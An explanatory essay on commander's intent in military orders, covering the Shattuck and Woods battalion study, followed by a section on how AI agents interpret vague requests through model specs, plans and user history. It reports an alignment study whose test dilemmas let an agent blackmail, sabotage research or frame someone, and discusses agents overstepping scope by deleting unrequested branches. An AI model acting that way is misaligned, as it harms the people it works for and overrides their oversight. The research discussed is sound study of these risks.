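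American officers began studying the German army closely in the 1870s. Patterson, in *Commander's Intent*, credits Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth, with bringing the practice of conveying intentions into the US Army. The practice entered the Army's first formal doctrine in 1905, but the term "commander's intent" didn't appear in the main operations manual until 1982. Under early doctrine, commanders shared their intentions much less widely than they do under current doctrine. By 1906, Swift held that, of those below the commander, only the staff needed to know what the commander intended to do in future operations. Staff officers posted around the battlefield would apply that knowledge on the commander's behalf.

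The German practice also depended on trust. Commanders got to know their subordinates personally and judged how much freedom each could handle. Subordinates could expect support for a decision made in good faith. The US manual of 1993 defined what an intent statement should contain but didn't discuss this relationship. Current doctrine lists mutual trust and shared understanding as principles alongside commander's intent.

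### Checking an order by repeating it back

Armies check whether subordinates have understood an order by having them explain it to the commander in a backbrief. This often happens in two stages. Before leaving the meeting where the commander gives the order, each subordinate says what the commander wants done and why. After planning their unit's part, each subordinate returns and explains how the unit will do it. American forces often call the first stage a confirmation brief and only the second a backbrief.

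The first stage can reveal, before any planning starts, that a captain has the wrong hill in mind, while the second can catch a captain who has the right hill but has chosen a route that another company needs. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* notes that the commander may also discover gaps in the original plan. In *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me What You've Heard*, Crissman (2022), a retired major general, treats intent, the confirmation brief and the backbrief as linked techniques, because commanders can't tell how clear an order was until they hear it back.

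Repeating an order's words isn't enough to reveal a misunderstanding. At Balaclava, Lucan could have repeated the order to stop the enemy carrying away the guns, and Raglan would have agreed. The error would have come out only if Lucan had said he was going to attack the battery at the end of the valley and his answer had reached Raglan.

Also, a backbrief checks how well subordinates understand the plan, but intent matters most when the plan fails. An officer can describe a plan perfectly and still choose poorly when something unexpected happens.

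### Thirty-two decisions outside the plan

In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (2000), Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods tested what happens when officers can no longer follow the plan. Shattuck was an Army officer who taught at the US Military Academy, and Woods studied how people control complex systems. Woods had found similar problems outside the military. In one study of technicians using an expert system (software that guides its user through a diagnosis), the correct solution departed from the prepared procedure in 78% of cases. In nuclear power plants, some operators erred by following the rules after circumstances had changed, while others erred by improvising without the knowledge they needed.

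The study involved four active-duty US Army battalions, of which two were armoured, one was mechanized infantry and one was cavalry. Each battalion commander received a realistic brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their companies' orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

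An investigator read all the orders and devised two situations for each battalion. In the first, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the second, the companies completed their mission more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The investigator judged that the battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to guide the companies in both situations.

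Each battalion commander said what he expected the company commanders to do in each situation. The company commanders then faced the same situations and reasoned aloud on video. They thought the exercise was practice in preparing orders and didn't know it was about intent. Finally, the battalion commanders watched the videos and judged whether each response matched their intent.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two situations, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 of the responses (53%) as matches, but Shattuck and Woods concluded that six of these were doubtful. In three, the company commander had chosen to stay in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misunderstood the information he was given. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had described, but the battalion commander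 accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

| Result | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched after the researchers' review | 11 | 34% |
| Matched by accident | 3 | 9% |
| Different decision, but accepted by the battalion commander | 3 | 9% |
| Judged not to match | 15 | 47% |

These results came after two weeks of preparation, a written statement of intent and a briefing back to the commander. Most agents in the experiments described earlier had only a single instruction. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because the officers faced harder decisions and the researchers scored them differently. But the officers' results show that people with a shared profession and a formal procedure also diverge when events depart from the plan.

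### What separated the officers who matched

Officers whose decisions matched tended to begin by working out where their own forces and the enemy were. They referred to the battalion order, including its procedures and statement of intent. They also recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before moving. The other officers generally didn't mention the statement of intent.

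The unsuccessful officers made several kinds of mistake. One decided to move his company to a new position without enough time to get there, so the enemy would have caught it from the side on the way. A few wanted more information before they would act. Some had been told where the enemy was but didn't take this into account. Others stuck to their assigned mission even though a major event elsewhere on the battlefield had put the battalion's larger aim at risk. In some cases, the battalion and company commanders understood a technical term such as "delay" differently without realizing it.

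Only some of these mistakes came from misreading what the commander wanted. A clearer order could help two officers who define "delay" differently, but the officer who tried to move without enough time may have understood the intent perfectly and lacked the tactical knowledge to achieve it. Shattuck and Woods don't report how often each mistake occurred, so we can't tell how much of the 34% reflects good communication and how much reflects good tactics.

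The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer didn't visibly do better. This is surprising, because people usually learn what their superiors want by working with them. But 16 officers are too few to rule out a benefit. Time served is also a crude measure of how well two people know each other's thinking, since a captain could spend a year carrying out routine orders without learning how the commander would respond to a destroyed bridge.

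### How much weight the 34% can bear

The study is small. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 52%. The episodes weren't independent, because each officer contributed two and each battalion commander judged eight. One commander who wrote unusually vague orders or judged unusually strictly could have changed the total considerably.

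The test was also a peacetime exercise. Nobody was tired or under fire, which should have made careful reasoning easier. But in a real operation, an officer could see the ground and might be able to radio the battalion commander or a neighbouring company. The researchers designed every situation to fall outside the plan, so the results estimate how well intent worked when the officers needed it. They don't measure how often plans break down.

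No company worked without a statement of intent, so the study can't show how much the statements helped. The match rate might have been well below 34% if the orders had contained only tasks. Officers who referred to the intent did better, but this may be because more capable officers are more likely both to consult the order and to make good decisions.

The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary variation in expert judgment. Two experienced battalion commanders given the same order and report might choose differently, and one commander might answer differently a week later. Former battalion commanders watched the videos and commented as neutral observers, but Shattuck and Woods don't report how often the observers agreed with the commander.

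The researchers compared each company commander's decision with the response the battalion commander had already named as preferred. They then removed three decisions that the battalion commander was willing to accept. Whether they were right to do so depends on what commander's intent is for.

### One solution or several

Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, approaches this using a distinction from the researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes. In a "problem-solving" style of command, the commander uses the order to lead subordinates towards his or her own solution, while in a "problem-bounding" style the commander sets limits within which they find their own. Alberts and Hayes associate the first style with the US Army and the second with the British, whose directives they say are often only a third as detailed.

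Suppose a battalion commander wants a company to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dark. The commander expects the company to defend a hill east of the crossing, but its captain moves to a wood on the other side. If the commander's intent is one specific solution, the captain's choice is a mismatch. If the intent is a set of limits on what the captain may do, the choice is acceptable as long as the enemy can't cross and no other unit needs the wood. A captain who leaves the crossing open to chase a retreating enemy fails under both definitions.

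In Stewart's reading, the battalion study measured whether each decision matched the commander's proposed course of action, a stricter standard than whether it fell within the broad limits of the commander's intent. Stewart suggests that the three different but accepted decisions, and some of the 15 rejected ones, may have been within those limits.

Adding back the three accepted decisions would raise the result from 11 episodes to 14, or 44%. The three accidental matches should stay out if the aim is to measure understanding. Nobody rescored the 15 rejected decisions by the looser standard, so the figure could be higher. It wouldn't be close to 100%, because a company that can't reach its new position before the enemy attacks has failed by any reasonable standard.

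Shattuck and Woods' own argument complicates Stewart's reading. They criticize statements of intent that specify one path to the goal, because such statements are useless when an unexpected obstacle blocks the path. They want intent to mark out a "solution space" in which subordinates can act freely. Yet they also hope subordinates will make decisions similar to those the commander would make in their place. Their scoring of the episodes is closer to this second aim, because their main figure counts agreement on a solution.

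Some evidence suggests that command style differs between countries. Stewart compares three studies of what belongs in a statement of intent. Klein and colleagues counted how often each type of content appeared in 35 statements from US Army exercises. Australian and British researchers asked officers to rate or list what mattered. The table ranks the main types of content, with 1 the most common or most highly rated.

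| Content | US statements | Australian officers | British respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Picture of the desired outcome | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sequence of the plan | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Higher-level purpose | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The US study treated the objective and the desired outcome as a single category, so both rank first. Only eight of the 35 American statements explained the higher-level purpose, while details of the plan took up more than a third of the text. Officers who have to find a solution need to know the wider purpose to judge what would be acceptable, though they may need to know little about it if they only have to follow a set solution.

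Stewart cautions that the American data show what commanders wrote, whereas the Australian and British data show what officers thought they should write. The American exercises also had no active division or corps above the brigade, so there was little higher-level activity to describe. A separate survey of 30 British and 30 American officers avoids the first problem because both groups answered the same question. More than 80% of the British officers considered the higher commander's intent more important than their assigned task or its stated purpose, compared with 40% of the Americans. However, the two groups may have understood "intent" differently.

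Wider bounds can make coordination harder. When Israel invaded the Sinai in 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders an objective, a direction and a deadline, and left the rest to them. On one occasion, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Each brigade may have been acting within its orders, but nobody was coordinating them. Two captains who each choose an acceptable position can likewise leave a gap between their companies. Copies of an agent face the same difficulty when they have to divide a job. Commanders therefore sometimes have good reason to insist on one solution even when several would work.

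Stewart doesn't consider either style superior. But a single expected answer is too narrow a measure of understanding unless the situation has only one good response. In a fairer test, the commander would set the acceptable limits before seeing any answers, and independent judges would decide which responses fall within them. Setting the limits in advance would also prevent commanders from excusing a poor decision because they like the officer or the reasoning.

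### Testing whether people know the limits

Other experiments have used measures closer to this idea. Stewart reviewed eight studies in a chapter of *Command Intent*, edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008). One proposed method asks the senior commander only whether subordinates' orders use the available forces to best serve the commander's intent, so subordinates can produce any solution that works. The researchers who proposed it hadn't yet tested it.

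In an Australian exercise, commanders and their subordinates independently ranked four possible reactions to a short description of an event. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but not with their commander. Comparing only the subordinates' rankings would not have revealed this problem. Repeated runs of one AI agent can similarly agree on a mistake.

In a larger test, more than 100 participants in a multinational command exercise read statements about what the commander wanted and marked each one true or false over four days. The commander had helped write the statements. Participants were right about 70% of the time. Someone who knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would average the same score. The test also shows where participants think the limits of the commander's intent lie, because the false statements describe things outside it.

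Teams that were organizationally closest to the commander did best. They were better at rejecting false statements, apparently because they tended to answer "false" when unsure, but no better at recognizing true ones. Participants in countries where English wasn't the main language scored lower but were just as confident. Since they didn't know they had misunderstood, they may have had little reason to ask for clarification.

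Stewart suggests that false statements were harder because orders concentrate on what a commander wants, so people often have to infer what the commander doesn't want. Klein put outcomes to avoid in a separate category, "anti-goals". Anti-goals appeared less often than any other type of content in the American statements, and the Australian officers rated them least important. A captain who knows that the commander wants to capture a bridge may still not know whether destroying a village in the process is acceptable. Professional and legal rules settle some of these questions, but many others depend on the particular commander and operation.

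Even the best of these tests is incomplete, because an officer can recognize that a statement is false and still fail to devise a workable plan. The accidental matches in the battalion study show that an officer can also choose the right action without understanding why it is right. A thorough test would record the decision and the reasoning separately. There is no validated scale for how much shared understanding a headquarters needs, so a score of 70% can't by itself show that communication has failed.

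### Explicit and implicit intent

The Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann divide a commander's intent into explicit and implicit parts. Explicit intent is what appears in the order or comes out in discussion. Implicit intent consists of the expectations behind it, which come from personal habits, military training, and cultural and national values. Commanders leave these expectations unsaid because spelling everything out would take too long and because they assume others will understand. Pigeau and McCann compare intent to an iceberg, with explicit intent as the small part above the water.

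People can coordinate when they share both the stated aim and the unstated expectations that bear on it, which Pigeau and McCann call common intent. At Balaclava, Raglan and Lucan shared the words of the order, but only Raglan knew which guns it meant. He could have specified them in a few words. Other expectations are harder to write down. Two commanders might both order a company to "hold the village", though only one of them would rather lose the village than half the company. Neither may think to mention this until the company is already losing people.

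Keeping intent short therefore carries a risk. A one-paragraph statement works well between people who share enough unstated expectations to fill in the gaps the same way, but it can mislead a newcomer or a foreign partner who fills them in differently. A longer statement helps clarify details such as which guns are meant, but it may also restrict subordinates to the plan the commander had in mind when writing it.

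The problem is made worse by timing, because commanders write their intent before an operation with one situation in mind, and subordinates may have to apply it hours later in another. Shattuck and Woods therefore recommend using hypothetical situations to check understanding. Shattuck also developed his experiment into a training method. The commander and each subordinate are filmed separately as they reason aloud about the same unexpected events, then watch the recordings together and discuss where their thinking differed. All four battalion commanders in the study had said they learned a great deal from seeing their subordinates' reasoning.

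*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tested a simpler version with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each team's leader described a scenario, asked a series of "what if" questions, and discussed the reasons for the soldiers' answers. The leader used a folded pocket card, so the team could hold the discussion in the field without a computer. Not all the scenarios concerned combat. In one sample, a soldier back from leave reports seeing a comrade's wife flirting in a bar. The team discusses what the leader would want done with that information, and whether the answer would change if the comrade were about to go on leave himself.

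After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, the soldiers' questionnaire answers were closer to their leaders' than before. About 70% of participants reported learning something about their leader's intent. They rated the method moderately useful, at an average of 3.7 out of 5, and those who felt they had learned more about the leader were more satisfied.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice or from spending an hour talking together, whatever the topic. Many of the teams were temporary, with a leader appointed for the day. Their members had little shared history, so they may have gained more than an established unit would. Orvis and colleagues measured agreement shortly after the discussion and didn't test whether it lasted or led to better decisions in a new situation. A stronger test would randomly assign established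 companies to "what if" discussions or ordinary planning, then give both groups situations like those in the battalion study. Judges who didn't know which group each officer was in would score the decisions.

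## Stated purpose, read-back and shared history as remedies for AI agents

Officers interpret an order using its stated purpose, a briefing back to the commander and what they know of the commander's thinking. AI agents have rough counterparts to these. AI companies write standing guidance on how their models should interpret requests, an agent can show the user its interpretations of a request or its plan before acting, and an assistant can draw on past sessions with the same person.

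### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and Anthropic relies on it in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action.

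Several of those rules concern vague requests. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Its October announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. By Mowshowitz's account, the revised Spec tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and to consider other evidence of what the person wants. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading where it can, and ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

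Covering every reading of an ambiguous request works better for answers than for actions. A chatbot can give an answer for each reading of a trivia question, but an agent that acts on both readings of "Delete the old branch" will delete two branches when the user meant only one.

The guidance on assumptions matters more for actions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German AI news article, says that a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. In the Spec's example, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the supplier's bank details have changed. Changed details make fraud more likely, and a mistaken payment may be hard to recover, so a short question is well worth asking.

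Almost any bookkeeper would check in that case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. A bill from a familiar supplier for 20% more than usual would be a harder test.

The revision also drops a useful distinction between misaligned goals and execution errors, which OpenAI (2025) listed separately in last year's version. An assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files has a misaligned goal, while an execution error can happen even when the assistant understands the task. The new version combines them as failures originating with the model. Mowshowitz would keep them separate. The distinction is useful because a clarifying question can prevent a misreading but not a faulty command.

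All of this describes intended behaviour. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### A purpose for the task at hand

Both documents apply to every task, so they are more like an army's field manual than the paragraph in which a commander explains one operation. An agent cannot learn from either one why a particular user wants a particular summary, so the user has to supply the reason.

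Stating the purpose of a request narrows the choice between readings only when one reading serves that purpose better than the others. If Gao and Xiao had added that they wanted to know whether a broker paid per share would have earned more, their question about trading volume would clearly have meant the number of shares. But "Delete the old branch so that the project is easier to navigate" could still refer to either branch.

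Stating a purpose can also lead an agent to do more than it was asked. An agent told to delete one unused branch may delete five others if it knows the user wants a tidier project. Armies accept this risk because they want subordinates to take the initiative, but a user who asks for one branch to be deleted probably doesn't want the agent to do so.

An experiment on stated purpose would therefore have to count wrong targets and excessive scope separately. It could give agents the full instruction, a shortened version, the shortened version with a purpose, or the shortened version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Suppose adding the purpose raised the share of runs that chose the intended branch from 70% to 90%, and the remaining runs all chose the same wrong branch. The chance that two runs agree would rise from 58% to 82%. Users might still be worse off if more runs also deleted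 additional branches.

### Training with reasons

Developers can also give a model reasons during training, before any user instructs it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using three fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over the three tests.

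| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

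Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. To get examples that included reasons, the researchers used instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics in its responses, then removed those instructions before training. The model's separate hidden reasoning was switched off, so the reasons appeared in the responses.

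The advice conversations were the most efficient training set. They were also the least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. As a final step in preparing them, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no further training. The model trained on the rewritten responses also had the best overall score on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour.

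The rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways at once, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. It also provides little evidence about vague requests, because a model that blackmails an engineer is closer to disregarding instructions than to misreading them. The study didn't measure whether the advice training changed which branch an agent deletes or how often it asks for clarification.

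Training can also fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests could improve test scores without improving results on separate audits. They demonstrated their more successful methods on older models. To learn whether training with reasons improves interpretation, researchers would have to train a model on one kind of vague request, such as requests about office work, and test it on another, such as requests about server maintenance.

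### Listing every reading with its answer

Reading back an order reveals a misunderstanding only if the subordinate says what he or she thinks the order means. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to do something similar with questions, by listing up to five interpretations with an answer to each. For example, when asked to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers.

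Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning. Their training data contained the valid answers to each question, but the method needed no written interpretations or clarifying questions. The reward took a different form for ambiguous and clear questions:

Ambiguous question: reward = matched answers / valid answers

Clear question: reward = matched answers / answers listed

The first formula, recall, rewards the model for covering the valid readings, and the second, precision, penalizes invalid ones. A database query counts as a match if it returns the same data as a valid query. For questions about a text, the model earns partial credit for overlapping words.

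If a question has two valid readings, listing one earns 0.5 and listing both earns 1. Adding three spurious readings to those two doesn't lower the score, because the penalty for spurious answers applies only to clear questions. On a clear question, the right answer plus one spurious answer earns 0.5.

These rewards favor listing more readings when in doubt. Adding a second reading raises the expected reward whenever that reading is more than 50% likely to be valid. Saparina and Lapata trained on three ambiguous questions for every clear one, to give the harder cases more weight. With only that ratio to go on, a model would average a reward of 0.875 by listing both candidates and 0.625 by listing only the one known to be valid.

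| Task and model | All readings found, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Recall, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, small model, prompt only | 45.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% | 40.6% |
| Questions about a text, large model, prompt only | 45.5% | 47.0% | 80.8% | 42.1% |
| Questions about a text, small model, trained | 61.0% | 53.5% | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| Databases, small model, prompt only | 3.8% | 30.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
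| Databases, large model, prompt only | 18.3% | 48.9% | 74.1% | 57.8% |
| Databases, small model, trained | 74.1% | 77.5% | 88.7% | 74.7% |

The small model is a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and the large one has 235 billion. After training, the small model found every valid reading far more often than the large one did with instructions alone. In a separate collection of database questions that it had not trained on, the share for which it found every valid reading rose from 9.3% to 49.1% after training.

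The penalty for spurious readings worked less well. On clear questions about a text, precision was 40.6% before training and 40.7% after, so the right answer usually came with at least one unnecessary alternative. Saparina and Lapata argue that where safety is at stake, giving extra readings is better than silently committing to a wrong one. That holds only if users keep reading the lists, and they may soon stop if every clear question gets two answers.

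Listing also scored higher than ACT, a method that asks clarifying questions, on similarity to the valid answers (83.0 versus 75.1). However, ACT ran on an older model, so the comparison is weak evidence that listing is better than asking.

Saparina and Lapata also tried sampling several separate answers, but this did not recover the full range of readings. When a model writes a list, the readings it has already given are in its context, so it can generate a different one, which separate runs can't do. Even if ten runs agree, there may therefore be a second reading that the same model could learn to list.

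### Lists of readings and plans for approval

Some coding products let an agent propose a plan and wait for the user's approval. The plan usually details how the agent will carry out one reading of the request, as a captain's second briefing explains how the company will take a hill. A list of readings instead shows what the request might mean before anyone has chosen one.

A plan can reveal a misreading to the user if it specifies what the instruction left vague. A user who reads "I will delete login-fix-2024, last changed in March" can object if that is the wrong branch, but "I will delete the old branch and confirm that it is gone" doesn't identify the branch, however carefully the agent describes the remaining steps. Even when the plan is specific, the user still has to notice what is missing from it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who saw AI-generated analyses rarely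 proposed a different method, and a user who sees one plausible plan may be just as slow to think of another.

A list of possible targets shows the user the alternative, but it leaves out most of what the agent will do. A user could choose the right branch and still not learn that the agent plans to rewrite the project's history to remove it. For a risky task, the agent could first list the targets that fit the instruction, then show the exact commands for the one the user picks.

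The agent's action also has to match the interpretation it showed the user. Three people checked 172 of the trained model's pairs of interpretations and answers, and judged that the two matched about nine times out of ten. In some of the failures, the model stated a correct interpretation and then wrote a query that didn't follow it. A user who approved the interpretation would miss this error unless they also checked the query.

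Approval covers only what the agent had found when it wrote the plan. In HiL-Bench, Claude missed most of the gaps in database tasks when it couldn't open the databases, so a plan written before the agent explores its environment will miss a lot. An agent that discovers a second old branch halfway through needs to check with the user again, even if the wording of the approved plan covers what it is about to do.

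### Learning from past sessions

People who work together for a long time stop having to explain certain requests. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (July 2026) introduced CAPA, a benchmark that tests whether coding assistants can learn in the same way. For example, a programmer might say "fix the error handling" and always mean that the program should retry a failed operation. An assistant that has seen this clarified before shouldn't have to ask again.

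To build CAPA, the researchers inserted six types of ambiguity into clear programming tasks. The dataset has 600 coding sessions, ten for each of 60 combinations of user and ambiguity. They kept 300 for testing. They evaluated 12 models with and without the same user's earlier sessions, and recorded whether the final code worked, whether the first attempt worked and how many turns the session took.

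The researchers place the history, as complete dialogues, in the model's context before the new request. The model has no permanent memory and is not trained further. At each turn it either asks a question or submits code, and the session ends when a submission passes or the turns run out. The researchers also propose a "gating" method that controls the use of a user's history without retraining the model.

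A question and a failed submission each use one turn, so a wrong guess counts as no worse than a question when performance is measured in turns. That is reasonable for a short program that the assistant can rewrite, but it would be a poor measure for an agent with permission to delete files, because the agent may not get a second attempt. The share of first attempts that work is more informative there, although it also counts harmless and damaging failures equally.

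CAPA's history is also more useful than most, because every past session shows how the user settled an ambiguity and the new request repeats a pattern from those sessions. Real records contain many routine requests and one-off exceptions. Time served under one commander, which brought no visible benefit in Shattuck and Woods' study, may also include many of both.

Preferences also go out of date. In a comment on *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, which is also the source of the retry example, a reader who works with coding agents warned that a stale memory is worse than none, because preferences change as a project develops. This is one programmer's opinion, but the worry is reasonable. In the earlier example, a question is worth asking once the chance of error exceeds about 8%. If a user's history points to the right reading 95% of the time, the chance of error is 5% and the agent should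 act without asking. But the old sessions would not reveal whether the user's habits have since changed. If they have changed in one case out of ten, and the old habit then always misleads, the chance of error rises to about 15% and the agent should ask.

OpenAI's October guidance addresses some of these problems. As KIberblick summarizes it, a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and weigh the benefit of using old information against the risk that it is outdated or misunderstood. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. For example, if a user who always wants retries asks for a different exception type this time, the assistant should change it.

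Shared history can help an agent understand a request, but it doesn't give the agent permission to act. A user who approved deleting an old branch last month has shown what "old" tends to mean in that project, but hasn't approved deleting another branch today. Similarly, in the invoice example, a long record of routine payments doesn't authorize payment to a new bank account.

### Where agents differ from officers

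Commander's intent is meant for officers who may be unable to reach their commander, or who would lose an opportunity by waiting for an answer. An agent can usually message its user in seconds, so users have less need to foresee every problem. A statement of purpose is most useful when the agent cannot get an answer, as when the user starts a job in the evening and goes to bed, or when the scaffold blocks questions once work has begun.

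Even then, an agent can often wait without causing harm. A military company that holds its position while the enemy advances may lose it, but an agent can usually delete an old branch the next day instead. An agent that can't reach anyone should therefore be slower than an officer to act on an inferred purpose. It could finish the work that doesn't depend on the missing answer and leave the deletion for later. A server failure at three in the morning is closer to the military case, because doing nothing also causes damage.

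The two traditions also differ on initiative. Under US Army doctrine, officers who are out of contact should depart from a failing plan within the commander's intent and report afterwards. OpenAI is warier. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model that acts on its own view of what someone wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they could regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

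Some officers in the battalion study disagreed about what "delay" meant, despite sharing training, vocabulary and a career. An agent has been trained on far more text than any officer has read, so it has a good idea of what most programmers mean by "old", but it may not know what a particular team means by it. Sometimes the agent also has information that the person giving the order lacks. For example, the files may show that a supposedly old branch changed this morning, and a good read-back would include that fact.

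Responsibility is harder to reproduce in AI agents. An officer has to answer for the result of misreading an order, which is a reason to check before acting. When an agent deletes the wrong branch, the user or the user's employer bears the loss, not the agent. Penalties in training can make a model more careful, but they come from earlier test cases and don't depend on what a particular user stands to lose. Access limits, backups and required approval for deletions have to provide some of the restraint that accountability gives an officer.

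Captains and coding agents can both earn trust and more freedom over time, but a software company can replace the model behind a product overnight, and the new model may interpret the same instruction differently. A captain's misreading usually affects one battle, whereas a model works for many people at once, so a flaw in how it interprets instructions can affect thousands of projects.

Agents are much easier to test than officers, however. Shattuck and Woods needed weeks of preparation to obtain a few dozen decisions, and an officer who had faced a surprise once would remember it the second time. A company can make a disposable copy of its own project, give an agent the same instruction a hundred times, and then repeat the runs after adding a sentence of purpose or requiring a plan. If 30 runs delete the wrong branch before the change and three do so afterwards, the company has learned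 how much the change helps its own agent, which it could not have learned from a field manual.
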